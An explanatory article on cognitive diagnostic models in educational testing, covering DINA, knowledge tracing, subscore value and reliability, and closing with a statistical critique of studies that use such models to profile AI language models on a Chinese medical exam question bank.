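Calling a skill "mastered" assumes that a pupil's skill profile stays the same throughout the test. This assumption fails if a pupil works out halfway through how to borrow in subtraction, or gets too tired to use a skill near the end. Feedback makes such changes more likely. In the follow-up studies that Tatsuoka cites, feedback was enough for some pupils to correct their errors, so a test that gave feedback could change the profiles it was supposed to measure.

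Tutoring software often uses *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which *Interpretable Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes. It has a slip and a guess, as DINA does, but also a chance that the pupil learns the skill between one problem and the next. If P is the probability of having the skill after an answer and T is the chance of learning it, the probability before the next problem is

P_next = P + (1 − P) · T

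Suppose that P starts at 0.5, T is 0.3, the slip is 0.1 and the guess is 0.2. If a pupil answers wrong, right, right, the probability that the pupil has the skill falls to 11 percent after the first answer, then rises to 73 and 95 percent. If the answers are right, right, wrong, it ends at 85 percent. DINA gives 72 percent for both sequences because it ignores the order of the answers.

Standard knowledge tracing models each skill separately, so it has no rule for items that require several skills.

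Diagnostic models for repeated tests allow mastery to change between tests but treat it as fixed during each one. Lin, Xing and Park (2020), in *Measuring Skill Growth and Evaluating Change*, combine a diagnostic model with growth curves to track changes in mastery over time and estimate the effect of teaching on each skill. This suits a test given every few months, as long as pupils learn little while taking it.

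### One route for everyone

A single Q-matrix assumes that everyone needs the same skills to solve a given item. The standard counterexample is pupils who subtract mixed numbers by converting them to improper fractions instead of borrowing.

In 2008, de la Torre and Douglas extended DINA to several strategies. Each strategy has its own Q-matrix, and the ideal response is 1 if the pupil has all the skills for at least one of them:

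η_j = max(η_j1, η_j2, …, η_jM)

Here η_jm is the ideal response to item j under strategy m, and M is the number of strategies. For 7 3/5 − 4/5, a pupil could qualify by being able either to separate, borrow and subtract, or to convert to an improper fraction and subtract. Slips and guesses then work as before.

The second route makes a right answer weaker evidence that a pupil can borrow. Suppose that all pupils can separate and subtract, half can borrow, and the slip and guess probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. If borrowing is the only route, a pupil who answers correctly has an 82 percent chance of being able to borrow. If half of those who can borrow and half of those who can't also know the conversion method, the chance falls to 62 percent. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can borrow would do better to ask for the working or set an item that can be solved only by borrowing.

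A pupil may also know a method but not choose to use it. Liao (2020) distinguishes strategies, which people choose intentionally, from skills, which they carry out without deliberately choosing them. Liao points out that conventional diagnostic models seldom separate the two. A pupil who can borrow may still convert every mixed number out of habit. The formula above gives that pupil an ideal response of 1 but does not show which method the pupil used.

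*Tracking student skills real-time through a continuous-variable dynamic Bayesian network* (2025) allows the skills that make up a composite skill to vary from case to case. For example, the composite may always require skill B but require skill A in only a share p of cases. If p is 0.5 and a pupil applies A correctly 40 percent of the time and B 90 percent, independently of each other, the expected success rate is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 63 percent. A yes-or-no Q-matrix would have to list A as either always or never required.

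### Causes or labels

Sending Ana to a lesson on borrowing makes sense only if her lack of that skill causes her wrong answers. If so, teaching her to borrow should improve her results on the borrowing items. In 2004, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results.

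A diagnostic model can fit well without meeting this standard. *Estimation of item parameters and examinees' mastery probability in each domain* applied DINA to the Korean medical licensing exam, using the exam's content domains as the skills. The reported fit was good, but the average guessing parameter was 0.65 and the average slip parameter was 0.23. This means that candidates who had mastered every domain an item required answered it correctly about 77 percent of the time, while those who lacked at least one still did so about 65 percent of the time. On one item, the figures were 98 and 96 percent.

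A content domain covers many separate facts, and a candidate can know some and not others, so "lacks the domain" means little more than "does somewhat worse on these questions". That may still help an exam board report strengths and weaknesses, but the percentage of correct answers in each domain would be a simpler measure.

Critics are especially wary of *retrofitting*, in which researchers attach a list of skills to a test that was not designed for diagnosis. Retrofitting is convenient because the answers already exist, but *Optimizing Large Scale Mathematical Assessments* warns that it models the skills less accurately and casts doubt on whether the latent classes are plausible. If nobody wrote the items to separate the skills, the researcher may have to choose skill labels that fit them.

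Better evidence comes from teaching a supposed skill and seeing which answers improve. Koedinger and McLaughlin describe an earlier study of this kind, in which pupils' learning curves pointed to hidden planning skills in geometry. Pupils who used a tutoring program redesigned around those skills reached mastery in 25 percent less time than pupils who used the original program.

Their own experiment tested the combining skill in algebra with 711 middle-school pupils. All the pupils worked on two-part story problems, and between these, one randomly chosen group practised substituting one expression into another, with no story, while the others practised one-part story problems. The substitution group did better on the final test, even though the one-part stories look much more like it. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Among pupils with above-median scores on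 an initial test, the substitution group scored 52 percent and the other group 44 percent. Among the rest, the scores were 24 and 20 percent. The 18 percent of pupils with the lowest initial scores did not benefit from the substitution practice, which makes sense if they could not yet write the parts they were supposed to combine.

If combining expressions is a separate skill, practicing it should help only with problems that require it. Among pupils with initial scores at or above the median, the practice did not help with the two problems that had been no harder than their parts, but it did help with the others. The results for all pupils fit this prediction less well. They improved by 14 percentage points on 5 · 12 · c, which had shown no sign of needing the skill, and did slightly worse on a problem that had shown signs of needing it. The experiment is good evidence that practice in combining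 expressions can improve performance on story problems, but weaker evidence about which items should have a 1 in that skill's column of the Q-matrix.

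## When does a skill profile tell more than a single ability score?

Ana and Ben each solved two problems out of four, so the Rasch model, a one-ability model, gives them the same chance of solving any further problem. For a new problem such as 5 1/4 − 3/4, that chance might be 45 percent. If the problem has the same slip and guess probabilities as 7 3/5 − 4/5 had in de la Torre's five-skill analysis, the diagnostic model DINA instead predicts an 87 percent chance for Ben, who can borrow, and 3 percent for Ana, who cannot.

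In a class with equal numbers of students like Ana and students like Ben, both models predict the same class average. A school that wants to compare classes or rank applicants may therefore need only the single score, but a teacher planning next week's lessons needs the predictions for each student.

For other new problems, the single score is more useful. If the next problem is 2/3 × 4/5, the diagnostic model can't predict who will solve it, because its Q-matrix has no column for multiplying fractions. A one-ability model can still make a prediction once other pupils' answers have shown how hard the problem is, since pupils who are good at one part of arithmetic tend to be good at the rest. An ability score can also distinguish between pupils who have mastered every skill on the list, whom DINA treats as identical.

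| | One-ability IRT | Multidimensional IRT | Cognitive diagnostic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for each pupil | A position on one scale | A position on each of several scales | A yes or no for each skill |
| Typical use | Ranking pupils | Comparing broad strengths | Choosing what to teach next |
| Basis for predicting a new item | Ability and the item's difficulty | Several abilities and the item's weight for each | Required skills, slip and guess |

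### Several continuous abilities

*Multidimensional item response theory* lies between the other two approaches. It gives each pupil several abilities, all on continuous scales. With two abilities, the usual formula is

P_j(θ₁, θ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_j1 · θ₁ + a_j2 · θ₂ + d_j)))

where the weights a_j1 and a_j2 set how much each ability matters for item j, and d_j reflects how easy the item is. Because the formula adds the abilities, it is compensatory.

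Researchers cannot determine from answers alone what the two abilities are. Suppose θ₁ is skill at borrowing and θ₂ is skill at finding common denominators. A pupil has the values 1.2 and −0.4, and a borrowing problem has the weights 1 and 0, so the weighted sum is 1.2. A second researcher might describe the same pupil by overall strength, (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2, and by the contrast between the two skills, (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2. The pupil's values are then 0.57 and 1.13, the problem's weights are 0.71 and 0.71, and the weighted sum is still 1.2. The sum stays the same for every pupil and every item, so both descriptions predict the same answers. The second researcher has rotated the axes by 45 degrees, and any other angle would fit equally well.

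A Q-matrix removes this freedom by setting an item's weight to zero for each skill the item does not require. The borrowing problem must then have zero weight on the second ability, which rules out the rotated description, where both weights are 0.71. If each ability has at least one item that requires only that ability, the axes can no longer be rotated.

A model with continuous abilities and a Q-matrix could therefore also report that Ana is weak at borrowing, and how weak she is. Evidence that pupils differ in more than one way supports reporting several results, but it does not show that each should be yes or no.

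### Profiles that form a line

The more closely skills are related, the less a profile adds to a total score. Suppose a test covers three skills and half of all pupils have each one. If the skills are unrelated, 25 percent of pupils have either all three or none. If each skill depends on an underlying continuous level, this share is 50 percent when the levels correlate at 0.5 and 78 percent when they correlate at 0.9. For these pupils, the profile does little more than classify them as strong or weak. Scores on different parts of a school test almost always correlate moderately or highly, as Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011) note in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*.

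A strict order among the skills goes further. Von Davier and Haberman (2013) make this case in *Hierarchical Diagnostic Classification Models Morphing into Unidimensional 'Diagnostic' Classification Models*. With addition, multiplication and exponents as the skills, the argument runs like this:

1. If pupils always learn addition before multiplication and multiplication before exponents, only four of the eight profiles can occur: no skills, addition only, addition and multiplication, or all three.
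2. Each of these profiles has a different number of skills, from 0 to 3. Anyone who knows the number knows the profile.
3. The four classes therefore form a single line from weakest to strongest, which amounts to a coarse ability scale with four positions.
4. An ordinary one-ability model may describe the same pupils as well or better, and with fewer assumptions.

They criticised *Hierarchical diagnostic classification models* (2014), in which Templin and Bradshaw analysed the English grammar test mentioned earlier. Four of the eight possible profiles had few if any examinees, which suggested that people learn the three skills in a fixed order. But a one-ability model fitted the answers best. In their reply, Templin and Bradshaw accept that the test measures a single dimension.

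A skill profile can be useful even when pupils learn skills in a fixed order. Three skills can be learned in six different orders, so a teacher who doesn't know the order can't tell from "two skills out of three" which skills a pupil has. A diagnostic model specifies the order in advance, so researchers can test it. The skills also remain distinct even if one always comes first. For example, pupils may always learn addition before powers, but they can work out 4³ without adding anything.

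This is a good reason to study the order but a weaker reason to report profiles, because once a teacher knows the order, each pupil's report contains only a number from 0 to 3. One-ability models can also include explanations of their scores. Sinharay and colleagues mention *item mapping*, which illustrates points on the scale with example items. A label such as "ready for multiplication" may still be easier to use.

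Templin and Bradshaw also point to their simulations, in which the hierarchical model always fitted better than the one-ability models when the simulated examinees followed a strict order. This shows that researchers can tell the two kinds of model apart if skills really are present or absent, but not that real pupils are like the simulated ones.

A skill profile reduces completely to a single score only if the skills follow one order, with each skill requiring the one before it. Borrowing and finding common denominators don't follow such an order, because Ana and Ben have each mastered one of these skills without the other. A skill profile can give more information than a total score if enough pupils in the population differ in this way and the test has enough items to identify them.

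Ma, Minchen and de la Torre (2020), in *Choosing between CDM and Unidimensional IRT*, looked for such a difference in a test of proportional reasoning built for diagnosis. According to *An example*, pupils taking tests of this kind solve equations such as 5/3 = 8/x or rank three orange juice recipes by their fraction of concentrate. Diagnostic models fitted the answers well, while a one-ability model with three parameters per item (difficulty, discrimination and a minimum chance of success from guessing) did not. This is evidence against a single ability on that test, but it does not show that each skill is either present or absent, because a model with several continuous abilities might also have fitted.

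### Do separate scores add anything to the total?

Test developers faced a simpler version of this problem long before they used diagnostic models. Many exams report *subscores*, such as a mathematics score and a science score, next to the total. Parents and teachers read these as a student's strengths and weaknesses.

In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a way to check whether a subscore is worth reporting. Luck affects every score, so his method concerns the *true* subscore, roughly the average an examinee would get over many equivalent tests. It compares an estimate based on the observed subscore with one based on the total score. If the total score gives a more accurate estimate, the subscore has no added value.

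Haberman measures accuracy by how much each estimate reduces the mean squared error, compared with giving everyone the average. The result lies between 0 and 1, and for the subscore it equals the *reliability* α, the correlation between scores on two equivalent tests. Suppose that a test has two equally long parts whose subscores have the same spread and the same reliability, and that the true subscores correlate at r. The accuracy of the estimate from the total is then

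(1 + r)² / (2 · (r + 1/α))

With a reliability of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.9, this value is 0.78. That is above the reliability, so the total score estimates ability on each part better than the subscore does. If the correlation is 0.6, the value falls to 0.63 and the subscore is the better estimate.

Sinharay and colleagues apply the method to an exam for future primary school teachers, with 30 items in each of four subjects:

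| Subject | Accuracy using the subscore | Accuracy using the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics subscore adds information beyond the total score. The total score, which includes 90 items from other subjects, predicts a candidate's true science score better than the 30 science items alone. The near tie in language arts is weak evidence either way because Haberman's method does not account for sampling variability, as *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out.

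Subscores based on fewer items are less reliable. Sinharay and colleagues made three shorter tests from the same exam, each with ten mathematics and ten science items. They used the first test to identify 384 candidates who looked strong in mathematics and weak in science. On each of the other two tests, only 68 percent of these candidates scored higher in mathematics than in science. For 373 candidates with the opposite pattern on the first test, the science score was higher only about half the time. If extra lessons had been assigned using the first test, many candidates would have received them in the wrong subject.

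Subscores often add no information beyond the total score. Sinharay surveyed 25 operational tests and found that 16 had no subscore that added information. In the other nine, only some of the subscores did. His simulations suggest that to add information, a subscore needs about 20 items, and its correlation with the other subscores, after correction for measurement error, must be below about 0.85.

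A skill in a Q-matrix is usually much narrower than a school subject, so it may take fewer items to measure reliably. Sinharay and colleagues note that personality questionnaires reach an average reliability of 0.75 with eight items per trait because each trait is narrow. "Mathematics" covers algebra, geometry and reading charts, so its items have less in common. Eight items on borrowing in subtraction might therefore be enough, although few diagnostic tests have eight items that require only that skill.

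Combining a subscore with the total often gives a better estimate than either one alone. In the teacher exam, this raised the accuracy to between 0.79 and 0.87. One candidate scored 12 points in mathematics, where the average was 19.4. The candidate's estimated true score was 13.1 from the subscore alone, 18.3 from the total alone and 14.4 from both. The higher-order DINA model similarly uses general ability when estimating whether a pupil can borrow in subtraction. This can make the estimate more accurate, but it also makes the profile more like the total.

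Sinharay and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a diagnostic model should show that it fits better than a simpler model and that its results add something to simpler scores. In 2011 they found few demonstrations of this. They note that André Rupp and Jonathan Templin, who work on diagnostic models themselves, had acknowledged two years earlier that there was not yet a very convincing case for the added complexity in practice.

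### Reliable classifications and reliable scores

Supporters of diagnostic models can answer the worry about short tests with *Measuring the Reliability of Diagnostic Classification Model Examinee Estimates* (Templin and Bradshaw, 2013), which defines a reliability measure for yes-or-no skills and compares it with the reliability of IRT scores. For tests of the same length, the diagnostic models' estimates were always more reliable. Templin and Bradshaw conclude that diagnostic models could make tests shorter, or give reliable results for several skills from a test of the same length.

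Classifying a skill as mastered or not is more reliable than scoring ability partly because the classification has fewer possible values and so ignores some differences. In the same way, it is easier to tell whether a person is taller than 170 centimetres than to measure their height to the nearest centimetre. If a pupil scores at the 5th percentile on one test and at the 45th on the next, the ability score changes a lot, but a report that divides pupils at the 50th percentile shows "not mastered" both times.

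It also matters whether the two groups really exist. Suppose a test has six borrowing items, masters solve each one 90 percent of the time and non-masters 20 percent, and the groups are equally large. If the teacher counts everyone with at least four right answers as a master, she classifies 98 percent of pupils correctly.

Suppose instead that there are no such groups, and pupils' chances of solving a borrowing item are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The teacher wants to know who is above 50 percent. The same rule puts only 84 percent of pupils on the correct side. As an ordinary score, the number of right answers would have a reliability of 0.75, and the teacher would need 18 items to raise it to 0.90.

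DINA would hide the problem, as it does with partly mastered skills. Fitted to these pupils, it would split them into a group that solves about 22 percent of the items and a group that solves about 78 percent. The average probability it gives to each pupil's assigned group would be about 90 percent, which overstates the model's accuracy.

*The Reliability of the Posterior Probability of Skill Attainment* proposes three more measures for reports that give a probability for each skill. *Using Simulated Retests to Estimate the Reliability of Diagnostic Assessment Systems* (2023) evaluates another approach, in which a computer simulates a second test for each pupil and researchers check how often the result stays the same. This shows how much luck affects the classification if the model is right, but checking whether the model is right requires a real retest or other evidence about the pupils.

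*Reliably Assessing Growth with Longitudinal Diagnostic Classification Models* (Madison, 2019) found in simulations that diagnostic models estimate growth more reliably than IRT models do. But diagnostic models count only a change from "not mastered" to "mastered" as growth, so they miss progress within either category.

### Profiles from tests built for one score

Most of the evidence from real pupils comes from retrofitting. Tests designed to produce a single score are poorly suited to this, because developers usually keep the items that best predict the total and drop those that seem to measure something else. An item that many strong pupils fail because they never learned to borrow in subtraction might be dropped, even though it would be valuable for diagnosis.

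Templin and Bradshaw, defending diagnostic models, argue that the way developers select test questions imposes a single dimension on the answers, whether or not the underlying knowledge has one. That may well be true, but it also means that a diagnostic model cannot recover the information the developers removed. Sinharay and colleagues quote a warning by Richard Luecht and others not to "try to extract something that is not there".

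Experts may list several skills for a test that the test takers' answers do not distinguish. For iSkills, a test of how well people handle information and communications technology, a committee identified seven areas of performance. The answers showed only one common factor, and models based on the seven areas did not fit, so the test reports only an overall score.

Retrofitted models sometimes fit better than a one-ability model. *Optimizing Large Scale Mathematical Assessments*, the study from Luxembourg, reviews work on large mathematics tests. Yamaguchi and Okada (2018) analysed how fourth-graders in seven countries answered TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science. Diagnostic models fitted better than one-ability IRT models, and those in which the effects of skills add up fitted best. These results suggest that one ability was not enough to describe the answers, but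 they don't show whether the additional differences are large enough to matter to a teacher.

Kunina-Habenicht and colleagues (2017) checked whether the separate skill results from a German arithmetic test designed for diagnosis predicted pupils' mathematics grades better than a single ability score. The test classified pupils reliably, but the skill results did not improve the prediction significantly. Grades are themselves a broad summary, however, so they may be a poor test of whether a profile helps a teacher choose a lesson.

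### A test built from a Q-matrix

The Luxembourg researchers tried to avoid the problems of retrofitting by specifying the skills before creating the items. For the national third-grade test, they wrote eight item models, which are templates for skills such as mentally adding numbers up to 100. A computer program generated items from these templates and recorded the skills each item required, so the Q-matrix came from the design of the test. Teachers and psychologists reviewed the results.

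The analysis covered 5,336 pupils, 135 items and eight skills: simple addition, simple subtraction, addition and subtraction with carrying or borrowing, multiplication and division, number patterns, larger numbers, units of measurement, and applying mathematics to real situations. Each pupil answered only some of the items.

The researchers also specified which skills must come before others. Pupils must understand number patterns before they can learn about larger numbers or units of measurement, which allows five combinations of these three skills. Simple addition comes before simple subtraction, and both come before multiplication and division and before harder addition and subtraction, which allows six combinations. Applying mathematics does not depend on the other skills, so it can be present or absent in any profile. This gives 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 possible profiles, compared with 256 without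 an order. Since these 60 profiles cannot all be ranked from least to most skilled, the collapse argument does not apply to the test as a whole.

*Optimizing Large Scale Mathematical Assessments* prefers an additive model with this order. It had the smallest average error in predicting the answers to individual items and gave profiles that were easy to interpret. Other measures favoured the additive model without the order:

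| Model | AIC | BIC | Average item error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, with order | 276,218 | 278,957 | 0.065 |
| Additive, no order | 273,929 | 276,667 | about 0.08 |
| G-DINA, no order | 274,758 | 279,004 | 0.085 |

Lower values are better in every column. The two additive models differ by about 2,300 points on both AIC and BIC, which is strong evidence that some pupils do not follow the assumed order.

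The comparison with G-DINA has another problem. The additive model is a special case of G-DINA, so G-DINA should fit at least as well before any penalty for its extra parameters. In the reported results it fits worse, which suggests the estimation stopped before finding the best solution. The researchers also compared the preferred model with G-DINA on 2,000 simulated data sets, and the preferred model did better on all of them. But they had generated those data with the preferred model, so this result is weak evidence about how the models compare on real pupils' data.

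Under the preferred model, about 22 percent of pupils had all eight skills. Another 13 percent had only simple addition and subtraction, and 11 percent also had the harder additions and subtractions. Many pupils had some skills but not others, so a skill profile tells more about them than a division into strong and weak. But some skills were nearly impossible to separate. The correlations between simple addition, simple subtraction and the harder additions and subtractions were all above 0.99, partly because the model imposed an order on them. Correlations between skills from different branches were often much lower, such as 0.43 between simple subtraction and applying mathematics.

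The estimated accuracy for each skill was between 90 and 99 percent. It was highest for simple addition, but 92 percent of pupils had mastered that skill, so assuming that every pupil had would have been right 92 percent of the time. Only 34 percent had mastered units of measurement, so assuming that nobody had would have been right 66 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 91 percent for the test. A teacher therefore learns much more from the test about measurement than about simple addition, even though the test is less accurate for measurement.

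The whole profile was correct for an estimated 68 percent of pupils, just below the 70 percent that the study gives as a usual minimum. About one pupil in three would therefore get at least one wrong entry, even if the model were correct. Only 58 percent would get the same profile again on an equivalent test.

Three pupils who each scored 43 show what a profile might add. The first had not mastered multiplication and division but had mastered the other skills. The second had mastered multiplication and division but not larger numbers, measurement or applying mathematics. The third had mastered none of these four skills. If these profiles are right, the pupils need quite different lessons. But a diagnostic model would also give different profiles to pupils with the same score if only one ability lay behind their answers and the differences were due to luck. The study did not compare the diagnostic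 model with a one-ability model, which would have been necessary to rule this out. The researchers had also used the Rasch model to remove poorly fitting items beforehand, which may have made the pupils' skills look more alike than they are.

### Dynamic Learning Maps

The largest routine use of diagnostic models in schools is probably *Dynamic Learning Maps*, an assessment for pupils with the most significant cognitive disabilities. More than 20 US states use it to hold schools accountable, according to Thompson, its lead psychometrician. Its results show which skills a pupil has mastered. Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction tells schools that these results do not come from a raw or scale score.

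Dynamic Learning Maps uses a statistical model simpler than DINA with a full Q-matrix, described in the *Modeling* chapter of its 2020–2021 technical manual. Each learning target has several levels, and the model treats each level as a separate skill that a student either has or hasn't mastered. Masters of a level have the same chance of answering each of its items correctly, and non-masters have their own chance, which is also the same for every item. No item combines skills, so the model doesn't have to specify whether each skill improves the chance of success by itself or only together with others.

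A pupil counts as a master only if the probability of mastery is at least 80 percent. Suppose that masters solve an item 90 percent of the time and non-masters 20 percent, and that both groups are equally large. A pupil who solves two of three items has a 72 percent probability of mastery and does not count as a master, but would with a cutoff of 50 percent. A pupil who solves three of four items has a 92 percent probability and counts as a master under either cutoff.

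Dynamic Learning Maps shows that a diagnostic model can work in a large official testing program, but states also have reasons other than accurate profiles for adopting a test. The order of the levels also needs evidence. *A Diagnostic Framework for the Empirical Evaluation of Learning Maps* proposes three ways to check such orders against pupils' answers and tries them on Dynamic Learning Maps. Wisconsin DPI advises schools to also look at other local evidence, because no single test can show everything a pupil has learned.

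### Does diagnostic feedback help pupils learn?

A skill profile that predicts grades no better than a total score could still be useful if it leads to better teaching. Few studies have tested this. In 2011, Sinharay and colleagues found a lack of evidence that feedback from subscores improves later performance.

In *Does Diagnostic Feedback Promote Learning?*, Tang and Zhan (2021) compared three groups of pupils over a series of diagnostic tests. One group received a diagnosis of their skills, another learned only which answers were right or wrong, and the third received no feedback. They found some evidence that diagnostic feedback helps pupils learn and works better than right-or-wrong feedback, especially for harder material.

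In this quasi-experiment, the researchers did not assign pupils to groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison also does not show that the statistical model was responsible for any difference between them. Diagnostic feedback identifies the skills a pupil should work on, but a teacher could also do that by counting the right answers for each skill. To find out what the model adds, researchers could give one group of pupils profiles from a diagnostic model and another group simple percentages for the same skills, then compare how much each group learns.

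## What did studies with expert skill lists find about AI models?

To diagnose AI models, researchers treat each model as an examinee, each benchmark question as an item, and each topic label on a question as a skill. The Q-matrix records which questions carry which labels. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* applies DINA in this way because multi-step mathematics questions often require several skills together. The formulas stay the same, but a benchmark may have thousands of questions and only a few dozen AI models to answer them, whereas the fraction test had 536 pupils and 20 items.

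*Exploring the Cognitive Knowledge Structure of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on human exam questions labelled using Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals. Two later studies, in medicine and accounting, used labels written by subject experts and reported which skills each AI model had mastered.

A larger literature combines language models with cognitive diagnosis to learn about students rather than to evaluate AI. *Knowledge is Power* (2025) uses language models to improve the diagnosis of students. In *Privacy-Preserving Heterogeneous Multi-LLM Federated Inference for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026), several language models read a student's answers and rate the student's mastery of the concepts that the Q-matrix lists for each question. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) estimates how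 hard items are by prompting a language model to answer like an examinee with a given skill profile. *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students* (2026) comes closest to evaluating AI because it places students and language models on the same skill scales, but only to choose the language model that can best imitate each student.

### Classification without slips and guesses

*Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 AI models across 22 specialties. That many specialties give about 4.2 million possible skill profiles, and 41 models are too few to estimate what share of models has each profile.

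Zheng and colleagues therefore used a form of *nonparametric classification*, which Chia-Yi Chiu and Jeffrey Douglas introduced in 2013. The basic method estimates no slips, guesses or class sizes. It compares an examinee's answers with the ideal responses for every profile and picks the profile with the fewest mismatches. The number of mismatches is called the *Hamming distance*:

d(x, η) = |x₁ − η₁| + |x₂ − η₂| + … + |x_J − η_J|

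where x_j is the score on item j and η_j is the ideal response. The table shows the distances for the three-item test used earlier, in which item 1 requires skill A, item 2 requires B and item 3 requires both.

| Profile | Ideal responses | Distance from right, wrong, wrong | Distance from right, right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A only | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
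| Both skills | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

An examinee who solves only item 1 gets the profile "A only", as under DINA. If an examinee solves items 1 and 2 but not item 3, three profiles tie for closest. Zheng and colleagues use this case to explain the value of diagnosis, and conclude that the student has both skills but struggles to combine them. The distances don't support that conclusion, and this method, like DINA, has no profile for such a student.

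Nonparametric classification is closely related to DINA. If all slip and guess probabilities were equal and below 0.5, the profile with the fewest mismatches would also have the highest likelihood under DINA. *Bridging Parametric and Nonparametric Methods in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Ma, de la Torre and Xu, 2020) shows that both approaches assign examinees to the class whose centre is nearest to their answers. The approaches differ in how they define the centre and measure the distance.

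The basic method works even for a single examinee because the ideal responses are fixed in advance. But according to *Consistency Theory of General Nonparametric Classification Methods in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Cui, Liu and Xu, 2023), the proof that it finds the right profiles requires masters to solve each item more than half the time and non-masters less than half. The Korean medical licensing exam appears not to meet this condition, since its average guessing parameter is 0.65.

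A *general* version from 2018 allows for examinees who have only some of an item's skills and sometimes solve it anyway:

1. Give each examinee a provisional profile.
2. For each item, set the ideal response to 0 for examinees with none of the required skills and to 1 for those with all of them. For a group with some of the skills, use the group's share of right answers.
3. Move each examinee to the profile with the smallest sum of squared differences between answers and ideal responses.
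4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the profiles stop changing.

The ideal response is a weighted average of the DINA and DINO ideal responses, which differ only for the partly skilled groups. Suppose that 40 percent of examinees with only A and 40 percent with only B solve item 3. The answers right, right, wrong are then 1.16 away from "A only" and from "B only", but 1 away from "both skills", so the tie disappears.

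The general nonparametric method does well in small groups of pupils. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Generalized Nonparametric Classification Method for Small-Scale Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, describe a comparison with G-DINA on a fraction test in 18 school classes of 7 to 30 pupils. The nonparametric method classified more pupils correctly in every class, 24.5 percent more on average. Most of G-DINA's estimated chances of success were exactly 0 or 1, a sign that the estimation had failed.

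### A medical exam for 41 AI models

Zheng and colleagues took their 2,809 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese question bank for medical students at the end of their fourth year, before licensing. Experts had labelled each question with one to three specialties. The bank is private, so the AI models are less likely to have seen the questions in training, but outsiders can't check the analysis. The models, all available by October 2025, ranged from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

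The top scorer, o1, answered 2,548 questions correctly, or 91 percent. According to the diagnosis, each AI model mastered 17 to 20 of the 22 specialties. All 41 models mastered the same 15 specialties, including cardiology and endocrinology, and none mastered liver disorders or the group "ECG, hypertension and lipids" (an ECG is a recording of the heart's electrical activity).

| Specialty | Questions | AI models with mastery |
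|---|---|---|
| ECG, hypertension and lipids | 48 | 0 |
| Liver disorders | 15 | 0 |
| Radiology | 3 | 36 |
| Emergency medicine | 52 | 39 |
| Anaesthetics and intensive care | 21 | 39 |
| Pharmacology | 6 | 40 |
| Neuroscience | 3 | 40 |
| Each of the other 15 | 21 to 454 | 41 |

Every AI model received the same mastery classification in 17 of the 22 specialties. The profiles differ only in the other five, which together have 85 questions, about 3 percent of the test. Zheng and colleagues note that o1 mastered the same specialties as the much smaller Internlm2-7B, and infer that larger AI models do not always have broader knowledge. This is weak evidence because so few questions separate the profiles.

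Three questions are also very few for judging an AI model's skill in radiology. If they count equally, a model needs two right answers to pass. A model that could solve 70 percent of all radiology questions would fail 22 percent of the time, and one that guessed at random among the five options would pass 10 percent of the time.

To show that similar scores can hide different profiles, Zheng and colleagues compare three AI models with between 1,890 and 1,914 right answers. They report that GLM-4.1v-9B-Thinking mastered two of the five specialties in which mastery varies, while MedGemma-27B and GLM-4-Air each mastered three. MedGemma-27B and GLM-4-Air would then have mastered 18 specialties each in total. But the study also lists the only six AI models that mastered fewer than 20, and neither is among them, so at least one of these results must be wrong.

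The study reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.99, which means total scores rank the AI models very consistently. With 2,809 questions, an average correlation of only 0.03 between questions is enough to produce that value. The high alpha is not evidence that the result for any one specialty is reliable.

### Does no AI model know about the liver?

Zheng and colleagues treat the two areas that every model failed as dangerous gaps, and warn hospitals against using the AI model DeepSeek-R1 in a liver department. The total scores don't rule out such gaps, since o1 gave 261 wrong answers and could have missed all 63 questions in the two areas.

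Still, the result is surprising. All 41 AI models mastered the neighbouring fields of gastroenterology and cardiology. If o1 did as well on liver disorders as on the whole test, it would typically miss one or two of the 15 questions. The chance of it missing eight or more, and so failing by getting most of them wrong, would be about 1 in 50,000.

The percentage of right answers in each specialty would largely settle the matter, but the study reports neither these percentages nor the Q-matrix. Its formulas and question counts suggest two ways the method alone could have produced the failures.

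The study used a weighted version of the general method, which divides each squared difference by p(1 − p), where p is the share of AI models that solved the question. If some but not all of the 41 AI models solved a question, its weight is between about 4 and 42. If all or none solved it, p(1 − p) would be zero, so the study set p to 0.0001, which gives a weight of about 10,000.

Suppose that no AI model solved one of the 48 ECG questions, perhaps because the answer key was wrong, and that the other 47 each had mixed results. Those 47 would have a combined weight of at most 1,975. If each question had only the ECG label, the unsolved question would outweigh them, and every AI model would count as lacking the skill. Likewise, if every AI model solved one question and the rest had mixed results, every AI model would count as having the skill. This could also explain why all 41, even Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct,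 counted as having mastered cardiology and 14 other specialties.

The other possibility involves questions with two labels. The published counts add up to 2,856 labels for 2,809 questions, so at most 47 questions have more than one. Nearly all questions therefore have fixed ideal responses of 0 or 1, and the general method adds little. But all 15 liver questions could be exceptions, for instance if they are also labeled "gastroenterology".

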